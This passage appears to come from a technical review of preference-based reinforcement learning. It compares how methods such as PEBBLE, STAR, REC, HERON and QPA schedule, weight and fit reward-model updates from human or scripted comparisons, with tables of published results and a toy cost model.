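REED helped most with 50 comparisons on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run. Performance with REED and 50 comparisons was still lower than without REED and 500 comparisons on Walker-walk (0.66 with REED against 0.74 without) and Cheetah-run (0.70 against 0.86), but higher on Quadruped-walk (0.83 against 0.56). Metcalf and colleagues' claim that the two give the same performance therefore overstates REED's benefit on the first two tasks and understates it on the third.

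They suggest that steadier rewards partly explain the better performance. On walker-walk, the benefit shrank as the difference in variance did, which fits this explanation. But on quadruped-walk, the gain from the version of REED whose variance they measured doubled from 0.27 with 50 comparisons to 0.54 with 500, even though the variance was nearly the same with and without REED. Something other than steadiness must account for much of that gain.

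A second experiment suggests that accuracy helps explain REED's advantage. Metcalf and colleagues froze the finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. Agents with a frozen REED reward still did better than agents with a frozen PEBBLE reward. On Quadruped-walk with more than 200 comparisons, they also did better than the original agents, which had trained while the REED reward was changing. The original agents may have done worse partly because they had to adapt to updates, but they also had to learn from the poor early reward models. On Walker-walk, the new agents usually did slightly worse than the original ones, much as Ibarz and colleagues found with some Atari games.

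REED also produced a case where a reward model could be steady without being accurate. On robot arm tasks, where successive states look very similar, one version often learned to predict the next state trivially, by giving every state the same internal representation and ignoring the actions. A reward model that relies on such a representation can't distinguish good steps from bad ones, even if its scores barely change. The other version was more robust.

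### Restraining the reward model and the policy

Bai and colleagues' STAR, which did well on offline tasks, also has a version for agents that learn while the reward model changes. This version keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase and relabelling, and adds one restraint on the reward model and another on the policy.

The restraint on the reward model addresses the stretching of scores. When a person prefers segment A, the usual loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so no gap is ever large enough. STAR trains the model to predict the preference with probability 1 − ε instead of 1, where ε is a small number. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap:

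$$R(A) - R(B) = \ln \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The best gap is 2.2 with ε = 0.1 and 4.6 with ε = 0.01. Widening the gap further increases the loss. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random doesn't have this effect, because a wider gap still lowers the loss when an answer agrees with the model.

STAR restrains the policy to guard against inflated Q-values. An ordinary Q-function may give too high a value to an action the agent has never tried in a given state, because the agent has no experience to correct the estimate. STAR trains a second, more conservative Q-function using only actions in the replay buffer, and penalises the policy for moving too far from the actions to which this second function gives high values. This should help after an update, when the new reward model may score untried actions too high.

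Bai and colleagues tested STAR on three walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs each. They divided each score by the score of SAC trained with the true reward. STAR averaged 0.94 and PEBBLE averaged 0.53. Meta-Reward-Net, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the Q-function is learning, averaged 0.70.

They then removed each restraint in turn:

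| Task | Full STAR | No reward restraint | No policy restraint | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheetah Run (return) | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open (success, %) | 65.0 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 |
| Sweep Into (success, %) | 81.2 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 41.6 |

In all three tasks, removing the restraint on the policy hurt more than removing the one on the reward model, so how the agent uses an imperfect reward seems to matter at least as much as the reward itself. The best value of ε was larger for tasks with few comparisons than for tasks with many, which fits the idea that the restraint prevents overfitting.

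The evidence on accuracy is more limited. In example runs on two tasks, the learned reward followed the true reward more closely with the restraint than without it. On Cheetah Run, Bai and colleagues also compared the agents' value estimates with the true reward their policies later received. STAR's estimates were 7% too high, compared with 25% for Meta-Reward-Net and 32% for SURF, another preference-based method. But a learned reward has its own zero point and scale, so unless the learned and true rewards were on the same scale, some of these gaps could come from different units rather than errors in the Q-function. Bai and colleagues did not measure how much the scores changed from one update to the next.

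### An ensemble for acrobatic drones

*Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that learned to fly repeated vertical loops. The method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), extends Preference PPO, so there is no old experience to relabel. REC makes three changes to an ensemble of reward models.

Each reward model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every step instead of a single score. The means add up over a segment, and so do the squared standard deviations. The predicted preference is

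$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left( \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}} \right)$$

where μ and σ are the totals for a segment and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the combined standard deviation is also 1, the model predicts the preference with probability 0.84. If the combined standard deviation is 3, the probability falls to 0.63. The model can therefore fit a surprising answer by becoming less certain, without necessarily making a large change to the mean reward.

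REC also adds a random bonus to the reward at each step. The bonus tends to be larger where the reward models disagree, which draws the drone towards behaviour that the ensemble can't yet score reliably. Before each update, the program tests every reward model on the newest comparisons and resets the worst one to random parameters.

With 1,000 comparisons from a scripted teacher and three runs, REC reached 88.4% of the performance of PPO trained on a hand-designed reward. Standard Preference PPO reached 55.2%. To see where an improvement like this comes from, Merk and colleagues added the changes one at a time on Walker-walk, where PPO with the true reward scored 931:

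| Method | Best average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preference PPO | 719 | 9 |
| with predicted uncertainty | 778 | 66 |
| with the random bonus as well | 829 | 56 |
| with resetting as well (REC) | 815 | 43 |

The random bonus deliberately makes the reward less steady, since the same step can earn different amounts on two visits even when the reward model hasn't changed. The average score still rose when the bonus was added. Resetting a reward model also disturbs the reward, and it brought no further gain. With three runs and standard deviations this large, the order of the last three rows is uncertain.

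On Walker-walk, REC's results varied more between runs than those of Preference PPO, although Merk and colleagues describe REC as making training more stable. REC's higher average may come from better exploration or a more accurate reward, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

They also trained a drone policy with 1,000 comparisons from a person and flew it on a real drone. Human preferences agreed with the hand-designed reward only 60.7% of the time, so the 88.4% measures how well REC recovered a scripted teacher's goal, which often differed from what a person would have chosen.

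## How often should the reward model be updated?

The best update interval depends on how fast the reward model goes out of date and how long the agent needs to adapt to each new version. Published intervals range from about 100 steps, at the start of HERON's traffic-light runs, to the 100,000 that Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari games. Some researchers keep the interval constant and others lengthen it during training, often to save human time or computation rather than to help the agent adapt.

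### Fixed intervals

PEBBLE holds its feedback sessions at a fixed interval. The table lists the settings from the original PEBBLE paper and the later B-Pref benchmark, both by Lee and colleagues. Where a cell gives a range, the value depends on the total number of comparisons allowed. The last two columns follow from that total.

| Task | Interval (steps) | Comparisons per session | Sessions | Steps covered by feedback |
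|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker and Cheetah (PEBBLE) | 20,000 | 40–140 | 10 | 200,000 |
| Quadruped (PEBBLE) | 20,000 | 20–70 | 20 | 400,000 |
| Button Press and three similar arm tasks (PEBBLE) | 2,400 | 64 | 39–156 | 94,000–375,000 |
| Sweep Into and Drawer Open (PEBBLE) | 4,800 | 128 | 195–391 | 0.9–1.9 million |
| Walker (B-Pref) | 20,000 | 50–200 | 10 | 200,000 |
| Quadruped (B-Pref) | 30,000 | 50–200 | 10 | 300,000 |
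| Button Press and Sweep Into (B-Pref) | 5,000 | 50–100 | 200 | 1 million |

On the walking and running tasks, a smaller budget makes each feedback session smaller but does not change when the sessions happen. PEBBLE therefore updates its reward model on Walker ten times, at the same steps, whether the budget is 400 or 1,400 comparisons. On the arm tasks in the PEBBLE paper, the session size is fixed, so a larger budget makes feedback last longer. Runs with different budgets on these tasks therefore also differ in the number of updates.

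The arm tasks have much shorter intervals and many more sessions, which a scripted teacher makes practical. A person would need about 56 hours, split over 391 sittings, to get through the largest budget of 50,000 comparisons at four seconds each, the middle of the range for Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

Between the two papers, Lee and colleagues lengthened the interval by half on Quadruped and roughly doubled it on Button Press. PEBBLE did fairly well with an error-free teacher in both papers, which suggests it tolerates changes of this size. The papers can't show which interval is better, because other settings changed too, including the segment length on the arm tasks.

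Update intervals counted in steps are hard to compare across learning algorithms. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues updated the reward of Preference PPO, their on-policy comparison method, every 32,000 steps on the walking tasks. PPO collects a batch of experience from many copies of the environment before learning from it. With 32 copies of Walker running for 500 steps each, a batch takes 16,000 steps, so the agent completes only two rounds of collecting and learning before its reward changes. PEBBLE's interval on Walker is shorter, at 20,000 steps, but its agent keeps learning from its replay buffer throughout.

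Bukharin and colleagues used the shortest fixed interval, 400 steps, for HERON on two classic control tasks. These runs are also short. An agent driving an underpowered car up a hill trains for 15,000 steps in total and begins learning after 5,000, which leaves room for 25 updates while it learns. (Meta-Reward-Net has a further interval, for the reward updates that depend on its Q-function.)

### Intervals that lengthen during training

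Christiano and colleagues requested comparisons quickly at first and then ever more slowly, a schedule they called label annealing. On the robotics tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy. After T further frames, the labelling rate as a fraction of its starting value was

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate is half its initial value at 2 million frames, a third at 4 million and a quarter at 6 million. The schedule was meant to balance early guidance with later correction.

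In a run of 6 million frames with 700 comparisons, 175 would come from the untrained policy. The formula would put half of the other 525 in the first 2 million frames, while a constant rate would put only a third there.

For the Atari games, they collected 500 comparisons at the start and then lowered the collection rate every 5 million frames, roughly in proportion to 5,000,000/(T + 5,000,000). The rate in the second block of 5 million frames is thus about half that in the first, and the rate in the third is about a third of that in the first. The runs lasted 50 million agent steps. If "frame" here means an agent step, there are ten blocks, with about 1,700 of the remaining 5,000 comparisons collected in the first and about 170 in the last.

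The Atari reward model trains continuously, so label annealing slows the arrival of new answers without slowing the updates. On the same assumption, a new answer arrives about every 2,900 steps in the first block and every 29,000 in the last. The reward model processes one stored comparison every ten steps throughout, so it processes about 290 between new answers in the first block and about 2,900 in the last.

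With human contractors, the labeling rate was uneven and only approximated the formula. Christiano and colleagues listed this unevenness as one possible reason why human feedback did slightly worse than scripted feedback on some games. A burst of answers can concentrate the comparisons in a narrow part of the agent's experience, even if the average rate is right.

HERON's schedule for traffic lights lengthens the interval between reward model updates as training proceeds. Bukharin and colleagues state that they train the reward model every 100 × 1.3^t steps, where t is the current time step. This can't be literally right, because at step 100 the interval would already be about 25 trillion steps, and each agent trained for only three episodes of 3,000 steps. The formula makes sense if t is the number of updates made so far, which gives intervals of 100, 130, 169 and 220 steps, and so on. A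 run of 9,000 steps then contains about 12 updates, compared with 90 at a constant interval of 100.

Read this way, HERON's schedule has the same shape as label annealing. If T steps have passed at the time of an update, the wait until the next one is

$$100\left(1 + \frac{T}{333}\right)$$

In HERON's schedule, each wait between reward model updates is 100 steps plus 30% of the training steps so far. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics runs, the gap between comparisons also grows linearly, in proportion to 1 + T/2,000,000, where T is the number of timesteps so far. HERON's schedule slows down thousands of times sooner, which fits its much shorter runs.

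The two groups slowed their updates for different reasons. HERON's comparisons require no human time, and Bukharin and colleagues lengthened the interval to reduce the computation used to train the reward model. HERON took about 25% longer on average than training on a hand-designed reward. Christiano and colleagues were deciding how to spread a limited supply of human answers. Neither group lengthened the gaps to give the agent a steadier reward.

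Kharyal and colleagues also ask for feedback less and less often as training goes on, but collect ratings instead of comparisons. Their method, R4, lets the rating scale change during training. Early on, when most behaviour is poor, the scale has fine grades to distinguish between poor attempts. As better behaviour appears, the method merges these grades into a single low one. This gets more information out of the early sessions, when a front-loaded schedule collects much of its feedback.

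### What changes when the budget is fixed

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 comparisons over 1 million training steps. They could hold 50 sessions of 20 comparisons, one every 20,000 steps, or 10 sessions of 100, one every 100,000 steps. Both plans average one comparison per 1,000 steps. The table compares the plans, assuming the first session takes place at step 0 and each answer takes four seconds.

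| | Every 20,000 steps | Every 100,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sessions | 50 | 10 |
| Comparisons per session | 20 | 100 |
| Length of a session | 80 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Average age of the reward model | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| Comparisons behind the first reward model | 20 | 100 |
| Last update | step 980,000 | step 900,000 |

The shorter interval keeps the reward model closer to the agent's current behaviour, but its first version is trained on only 20 answers. If a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, about two of those will be wrong. The longer interval starts with 100 answers, which gives a better estimate of what the person wants. But all 100 concern the behaviour of an agent that has not yet learned the task, and the next correction comes only after 100,000 steps.

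The agent's learning speed also matters. In the earlier example of a robot standing still, an agent with PEBBLE's settings needed about 55,000 gradient steps to stop overvaluing the standing position. At one gradient step per environment step, it would finish adapting within the longer interval but not within the shorter one. The shorter interval isn't necessarily worse, because if successive updates all lower the value of standing, the agent can keep moving in the right direction without ever catching up. It loses more when the updates alternately raise and lower that value, which is more likely when each update is based on a few noisy answers.

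If every session takes the same number of gradient steps, 50 sessions also train the reward model five times as much as 10. Shortening the interval between sessions without reducing the steps per session therefore makes the reward model fit its comparisons more closely.

The people giving feedback may prefer fewer sessions, regardless of what is best for the agent. Fifty sessions of 80 seconds are awkward to fit into a day, since the waiting between them can take far longer than the answering. Language model developers use much larger batches and retrain in a few big rounds.

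### A toy model of the trade-off

A simple formula shows how an interval in the middle can be best. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Let K be the update interval in thousands of steps, and let

$$\text{cost} = aK + \frac{b}{K}$$

The first term represents the loss from a stale reward model. If the agent's behaviour drifts away from the compared segments at a steady pace, the average error in its reward grows in proportion to the interval K. The second term represents the disruption caused by updates. If every update sets the agent back by the same amount, the loss per thousand steps is proportional to the number of updates, and so to 1/K.

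With a = 0.01 and b = 4, the costs are:

| Interval (thousands of steps) | Stale reward | Disruption | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The best interval is the square root of b/a, here 20,000 steps, where the two terms in the total are equal. The total changes slowly around that point: doubling or halving the interval adds 25%, while changing it by a factor of four more than doubles the total. Moving from 20,000 steps to 30,000, as Lee and colleagues did on Quadruped, would add only 8%. If real agents behave anything like this, an experiment comparing two similar intervals over ten noisy runs will probably find no difference.

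The formula only partly supports lengthening the interval over time. As the agent's behavior settles, it drifts more slowly and a falls. If a drops to a quarter of its value, the best interval doubles to 40,000 steps. But b may fall too, because 20 new answers change a reward model less when it already has 900 than when it has 50. If both fall by the same factor, the best interval does not change.

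The weakest assumption is that every update causes the same disruption. After a longer interval, the agent has moved further from the behaviour that people compared, so the next update has more to correct. If the disruption from each update grows in proportion to the interval, total disruption is the same for every K, and the shortest interval is always best. This would favour the continuous training in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, where the reward changes constantly but only slightly each time. The case for a longer interval therefore depends on small updates causing disproportionate disruption, for example because each one contains noise from a small batch of answers.

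The formula also assumes that staleness builds up at a constant rate. Reward hacking can begin abruptly when the agent happens on an exploit, and if it trains for another 50,000 steps before anyone checks, it may by then do little but use that exploit. The formula leaves out human time and the computation needed to retrain the reward model and relabel the replay buffer after every update.

### What experiments on schedules have tested

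B-Pref directly tests when to collect a fixed number of comparisons. Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE agents on three schedules, with ten runs of each, using an error-free scripted teacher. The uniform schedule uses the same number of comparisons in every session. The decay schedule starts with sessions twice as large as the uniform schedule's and shrinks them over time, much like label annealing. The increase schedule starts with sessions half as large as the uniform schedule's and enlarges them.

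Neither alternative helped much in most environments, and Lee and colleagues judged both less effective than the uniform schedule. This is evidence against the idea that asking more questions early is generally better, at least for PEBBLE.

This may not carry over to the agents that Christiano and colleagues trained. PEBBLE's agent explores before its first feedback session, so even its earliest comparisons cover fairly varied behaviour. Its sessions also end early. On Walker, the tenth and last comes about 200,000 steps after feedback begins, and the reward model stays fixed in any training after that. If the run is much longer, a schedule that is uniform over those ten sessions is front-loaded relative to the whole run.

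The schedules tested were probably also mild. Lee and colleagues give the decay as roughly T/(t + T), where t is the current step and T is the length of an episode. With episodes of 1,000 steps and sessions 20,000 steps apart, that formula would make the first session more than four times the uniform size, rather than twice. A steeper schedule might have helped or hurt more.

The experiment also does not settle how often the reward should change, because all three schedules update the reward model at the same steps and differ only in the number of new answers in each update.

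Lee and colleagues varied the interval while tuning Preference PPO for the arm tasks. They chose among intervals of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 steps, and among five session sizes between 50 and 1,000 comparisons. They report results only for the tuned agents, not for each setting, so we can learn little from the search about the effect of the interval. The two choices also interact, since a longer interval with the same session size means fewer comparisons per step.

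McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment comes closer, because it kept the number of comparisons constant. But longer gaps between collections also meant more total training. That could explain why the original agents did better when the gaps were longer, even if the steadier reward didn't help them.

A cleaner test would hold constant the agent's total training, the number of comparisons and the number of gradient steps on the reward model. It would also need widely spaced update intervals, such as 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 steps, because performance may vary little across a wide range around the best interval. Even then, a longer interval would change which behaviour the comparisons cover, because the agent learns between sessions. No experiment can remove that effect entirely, but researchers could measure it by freezing each final reward model and testing it on the same set of segments.

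### Holding the policy still

*Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) challenges the intuition that a learner in a changing world should update as often as it can. (The first author is Hyunin Lee, not the Kimin Lee of PEBBLE and B-Pref.) The agent in this paper has to keep up with an environment that changes by itself over time; it does not learn from human preferences.

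Their opening example is a system that recommends one of two items to a user. The user likes the second item now and will switch to the first at some unknown moment. The system loses reward before the switch if it moves its recommendations towards the first item too quickly, and after the switch if it moves them too slowly. Updating faster doesn't help if the system can't predict when the switch will come.

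In the general version, the agent trains its policy for a number of iterations, each taking one second, then keeps the policy fixed for some seconds before training again. In the paper's 30-second example, the agent starts training at seconds 0, 13 and 25, for 10, 4 and 5 iterations, so it keeps its policy fixed for 3 seconds after the first round and 8 after the second. Before each round, the agent uses a weighted sum of past estimates to forecast the Q-function at the start of the next round, and it trains the policy on that forecast.

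The measure of success is dynamic regret, which adds up how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy at each moment:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( V_t^{*} - V_t^{\pi_t} \right)$$

Here V* is the value of the best policy for the environment at time t, and the other term is the value of the policy the agent is using. Hyunin Lee and colleagues derived an upper bound on this regret and the ratio of training to holding that minimizes the bound. The bound is smaller when the agent sometimes holds its policy than when it updates continuously. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the actual regret is lower, but in three simulated environments, agents that sometimes held their policies also earned more reward than agents that updated continuously.

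This result counts against a general rule that more frequent updating is better, but it doesn't give an update interval for a reward model. Hyunin Lee and colleagues pause updates to the policy while the environment keeps changing, whereas a longer interval in preference learning keeps the reward model fixed while the policy changes. Their agent also can't predict when its environment will change, while a preference-learning program updates the reward model itself, so the timing of each change is known.

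The closest counterpart would be to freeze the policy for a while after each reward update, so that the Q-function can adjust to the new reward before the policy resumes training. That could reduce disruption without lengthening the time between reward updates.

### Updating when a measurement calls for it

A schedule based on the step count doesn't depend on what the agent is doing. PEBBLE updates its reward model every 20,000 steps on Walker, whether the robot has just learned to stand or has been walking the same way since the last session. A triggered schedule would instead start a session when some quantity crosses a threshold. That quantity could be the accuracy of the reward model, disagreement in an ensemble or the drift of the policy.

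Accuracy is the most direct trigger for an update, but it has to be measured on new behaviour. A trigger based on fresh comparisons could detect a drop like the one in HERON's accuracy after its random phase. HERON's program generates these comparisons automatically, but with human judges, the check uses up some of the budget.

Small checks are also unreliable. Suppose the reward model normally predicts 80% of answers correctly, and the rule is to update it when it predicts 75% or fewer of the new ones correctly. With 20 fresh comparisons, the rule would trigger an unnecessary update 37% of the time. If the true accuracy had fallen to 70%, the rule would miss the fall 24% of the time. With 100 comparisons, each error would occur a little over 10% of the time, but each check would use a tenth of a 1,000-comparison budget. The reward model can learn from those answers afterwards, but by the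 time a person has given 100 of them, the program might as well update the model.

Ensemble disagreement needs no human answers, so the program can measure it at every step. Christiano and colleagues used it to choose which pairs to show people, and the program could also use it to decide when to show them. However, they called it a crude approximation to uncertainty and found that choosing pairs by it made performance worse on some tasks. It would also fail to trigger a request for human answers when all the reward models give the same falsely high score to some behaviour, because the models would agree.

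Policy drift is just as easy to measure. The program can keep a copy of the policy from the last update and check how differently the current one acts in the same states. Scheduling feedback sessions by drift would give more sessions while the agent is learning quickly and fewer once it has settled, without anyone having to guess the right decay in advance. But the policy may change a lot while staying within behaviour that people have already compared, or find an exploit after only a small change.

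A fixed drift threshold may also make the interval between updates depend too strongly on the speed of learning. If the agent changes at a quarter of its former speed, the interval becomes four times as long. In the toy model, the best interval would only double, assuming each update is as disruptive as before.

Christiano and colleagues, PEBBLE and HERON all use schedules based on the step count, so their results give no evidence about triggers. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that their fixed rules did not beat the uniform one, and they proposed an adaptive schedule as future work. They suggested using meta-gradients, which adjust a learning algorithm's settings by gradient descent while the agent trains. Any adaptive rule would make feedback sessions harder to plan, because people would have to be available whenever a session was triggered.

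## Which comparisons should each update learn from, and how closely should it fit them?

In the last of its ten feedback sessions on Walker, PEBBLE has 1,260 stored comparisons and receives 140 more. The new ones show how the robot moves now, while many of the old ones show it falling over. The program has to weight the two groups and set how closely the reward model should match the answers, some of which may be wrong.

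### All comparisons or only recent ones?

PEBBLE's reward model trains on every comparison collected so far, and Lee and colleagues kept this rule in B-Pref. As the collection grows, each new batch has less influence. In the last session on Walker, the 140 new comparisons make up a tenth of the data.

Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would still carry enough weight once the total became large. New comparisons can show behaviour unlike any seen before.

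Dropping old comparisons probably had a modest effect. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, each one still in the buffer counts 1.8 times as much as it would if none had been dropped. The buffer also reaches far back, because the program requested comparisons more and more slowly. If a frame in the schedule means an agent step, the 500 comparisons from the untrained policy are all gone by about step 14 million, but at step 50 million the buffer still goes back to about step 7 million and so covers most of the run.

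Dropping comparisons can make the reward model forget what it learned from them. Suppose a walking robot's reward model learned from early comparisons that falling is bad. A robot that walks well rarely falls, so later comparisons seldom show a fall. Once the early comparisons have left the buffer, nothing in the loss keeps the score for falling low. Later updates change the same network parameters to separate good walking from slightly better walking, and the score for falling may drift upwards as a result.

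This error would not affect an on-policy agent much until it started falling again, and people would then see the falls and mark them down. An off-policy agent is more exposed because its replay buffer may still hold thousands of steps from early falls, and relabelling gives all of them the new, mistaken score at once. The Q-function can then overestimate the value of falling before the robot has fallen again. This is a reason for PEBBLE to keep its old comparisons for as long as it keeps its old experience.

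Christiano and colleagues didn't compare agents with and without the 3,000-comparison limit, so their results don't show how much the limit helped or how much the reward model forgot.

### How closely to fit the answers

Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. If so, about 5% of all answers are wrong, because half of the random ones are right by luck. On pairs with a clear winner, a reward model that always gives the better option a probability of 0.95 then has an average loss of 0.20. A training loss far below that, such as 0.05, means that the model has also learned to reproduce the mistakes.

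To detect overfitting, they held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, or about 37%, for each reward model in the ensemble and trained the model on the rest. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, limited how closely each model could fit the training comparisons. They adjusted its strength during training to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

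With a training loss of 0.40, for example, the held-out loss should lie between 0.44 and 0.60. If it rises to 0.70, the model is fitting details that don't carry over to other comparisons and needs a stronger penalty. If it is only 0.41, the penalty can be weakened so that the model fits more closely. An adjustable penalty suits a reward model that keeps receiving data, because a network that easily memorises 200 comparisons may struggle to memorise 3,000.

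However, the held-out comparisons come from the same past behaviour as the training ones, so the ratio can stay within its limits while the model is badly wrong about something the agent has just started doing. The ratio can be used to limit overfitting to noise, but not to detect distribution shift.

In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues describe no such check. They give the optimiser, the learning rate and the size of the networks, but no rule for when to stop taking gradient steps in a session. The stopping point may not matter much with an error-free teacher, but it can with a person. Suppose training stops once the model reproduces 97% of the stored answers. If 10 out of 100 answers are wrong, the model can reach 97% only by reproducing at least seven of the mistakes. Overfitting of this kind may be one reason why the methods in B-Pref often did badly with teachers that made errors,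 although the benchmark doesn't isolate its effect.

### Continuing from the current weights or starting again

PEBBLE initialises the reward model's weights randomly once, at the start of training, and each later session starts from the weights the last one produced. This saves computation and should help keep the reward steady, since behaviour outside the new comparisons will often keep roughly its old score. A network retrained from scratch can fit the same comparisons equally well but score unfamiliar behaviour very differently, because those scores depend partly on the random starting weights.

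Continuing to train the existing model also favours old comparisons. If each of ten sessions makes the same number of passes through all the stored comparisons, the model trains on those from the first session ten times as often as those from the last. It therefore has ten times as many chances to learn any mistakes among them. Retraining from scratch gives every comparison the same number of passes.

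Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches. The closest evidence comes from Merk and colleagues' drone method, where resetting one ensemble member before each update brought no gain, though the other members kept their weights. Another option is to restart the members one at a time, which would change their average less at each update than restarting them all together.

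### Asking about what the agent does now

An update can learn only from the pairs that someone has been asked to compare. Choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagrees has helped on some tasks but not others. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs this way beat random choice on Quadruped but brought no extra gain on Walker or Cheetah.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer the explanation that the reward model may be most uncertain about behaviour the agent has abandoned. Asking people about that behaviour improves the reward model overall but has little effect on what the agent learns next.

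They showed this with an agent that crosses a square from one corner region to the opposite corner. The agent trained with PEBBLE on only eight comparisons, one per session, each between two five-step segments. Choosing segments at random and choosing them by disagreement both tended to pick ones far from where the current policy went. The agent learned faster when segments came only from its recent behaviour. The resulting reward differed from the true one, the negative distance to the goal, but discouraged detours more strongly.

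Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound on the error in the agent's value estimates. Let ε be the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour, and α the Q-function's average error in estimating the total of that learned reward. The average error relative to the true value is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With a discount γ of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can contribute up to 1.0. Errors on behaviour the policy never produces don't appear in the formula.

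They present the bound as an intuition, and it covers only how accurately the agent values its current behaviour. To improve, the agent also has to judge actions it doesn't yet take. If one of those actions has a falsely high score, questions about recent behaviour can correct it only after the agent has begun to take that action.

### What happened when PEBBLE asked only about recent behaviour

Hu and colleagues' method, QPA (query-policy alignment), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

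- It picks pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. PEBBLE's selection buffer in these experiments held 100.
- While feedback lasts, half of the experience on which the agent trains comes from those recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer.
- It cuts each compared pair of 50-step segments into 20 pairs of shorter snippets, which all inherit the original answer.

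The first change is large. If PEBBLE chose at random from 100 trajectories, only about 1% of its pairs would have both segments from the last ten. On Walker, where a trajectory is about 1,000 steps and the update interval is 20,000, QPA draws its queries only from behaviour in the second half of the current interval. The reward model still trains on every comparison collected so far.

The table gives final results with an error-free scripted teacher and five runs, followed by standard deviations. The last three rows are success rates.

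| Task | Comparisons | True reward | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 949 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 812 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 925 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 |
| Door-unlock (%) | 2,000 | 100 | 74 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 |
| Drawer-open (%) | 3,000 | 92 | 58 ± 41 | 65 ± 43 |
| Door-open (%) | 3,000 | 100 | 80 ± 40 | 84 ± 15 |

On Walker-walk the gain is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On Quadruped-walk and the three arm tasks the gain is smaller than its standard error, so those results would be weak evidence on their own. But QPA had the higher average in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues list, which is harder to explain by chance, even though several combinations repeat the same task.

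These scores are for all three changes together. In a separate test on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, Hu and colleagues changed only the choice of pairs. The compared segments became much more typical of the current policy, and performance improved considerably. When they let QPA draw 20% or 50% of its pairs from the whole replay buffer, performance on the walking and running tasks fell. These results are good evidence that asking about recent behaviour helps when comparisons are scarce.

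The behaviour being compared can be too recent. If the buffer is very small, the two segments in a pair are likely to be similar, so the model learns little from the answer. On Quadruped-run, a buffer of 50 trajectories was too large to bring any improvement, but Hu and colleagues used 30 or 60 on the arm tasks, so the best size seems to depend on the task.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also concentrate questions near the current policy. They report that making the reward model more accurate in this region makes policy learning more reliable, and that encouraging variety in the feedback makes each answer more useful. This is consistent with the problem with very small buffers, since near-identical pairs waste a person's time even when they are up to date.

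A reward model that is accurate only near the current policy may go out of date sooner. On some of the four-legged robot's tasks, QPA learned faster at first than an agent given the true reward, but stalled when the feedback stopped. The model may also be less useful for training another agent, as were McKinney and colleagues' reward models that had learned mostly from good running. Hu and colleagues did not test this by training new agents on their finished reward models.

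### When people answer unevenly or change how they judge

Christiano and colleagues' contractors booked slots in a spreadsheet and could start up to 10 minutes early or late for robot tasks, or 30 minutes for Atari. On the Atari games, their comparisons were often about as useful as 40% fewer scripted comparisons, so 5,500 human comparisons would be equivalent to about 3,300 scripted ones.

Christiano and colleagues suggested mistakes, disagreement between contractors on the same run, and the uneven pace of the answers as possible reasons. They didn't measure how much each contributed. The uneven pace causes more trouble when the number of stored comparisons is limited. If contractors give 1,000 answers in one busy stretch, those answers fill a third of a 3,000-comparison buffer with a narrow range of behaviour and push out 1,000 older ones. Limiting how many comparisons the buffer keeps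 from any one stretch of training would reduce the problem.

A contractor may also judge differently after the first hundred clips than at the start. This is a problem when people change their minds about what "better" means, for instance when they realise that a move they had been rewarding loses the game. Rising standards alone do no harm, because a comparison records only which segment is better.

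Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated something similar with demonstrations instead of comparisons. A program watched a demonstrator who was still learning a small grid world, and had to work out which of 25 possible rewards the demonstrator was pursuing. When the program wrongly assumed that the demonstrator's behaviour was fixed, the probability it gave the true reward after 181 demonstrations was barely above the 4% expected from random guessing, and the earliest demonstrations misled it most. It did much better when it allowed for learning, even if its assumptions about how the demonstrator learned were somewhat wrong.

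Giles and Chan take the result from simulated demonstrators in a tiny world as support for letting people practise before data collection begins, though it is weak evidence about people who compare video clips. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors this practice by telling them to play each game for five minutes first.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

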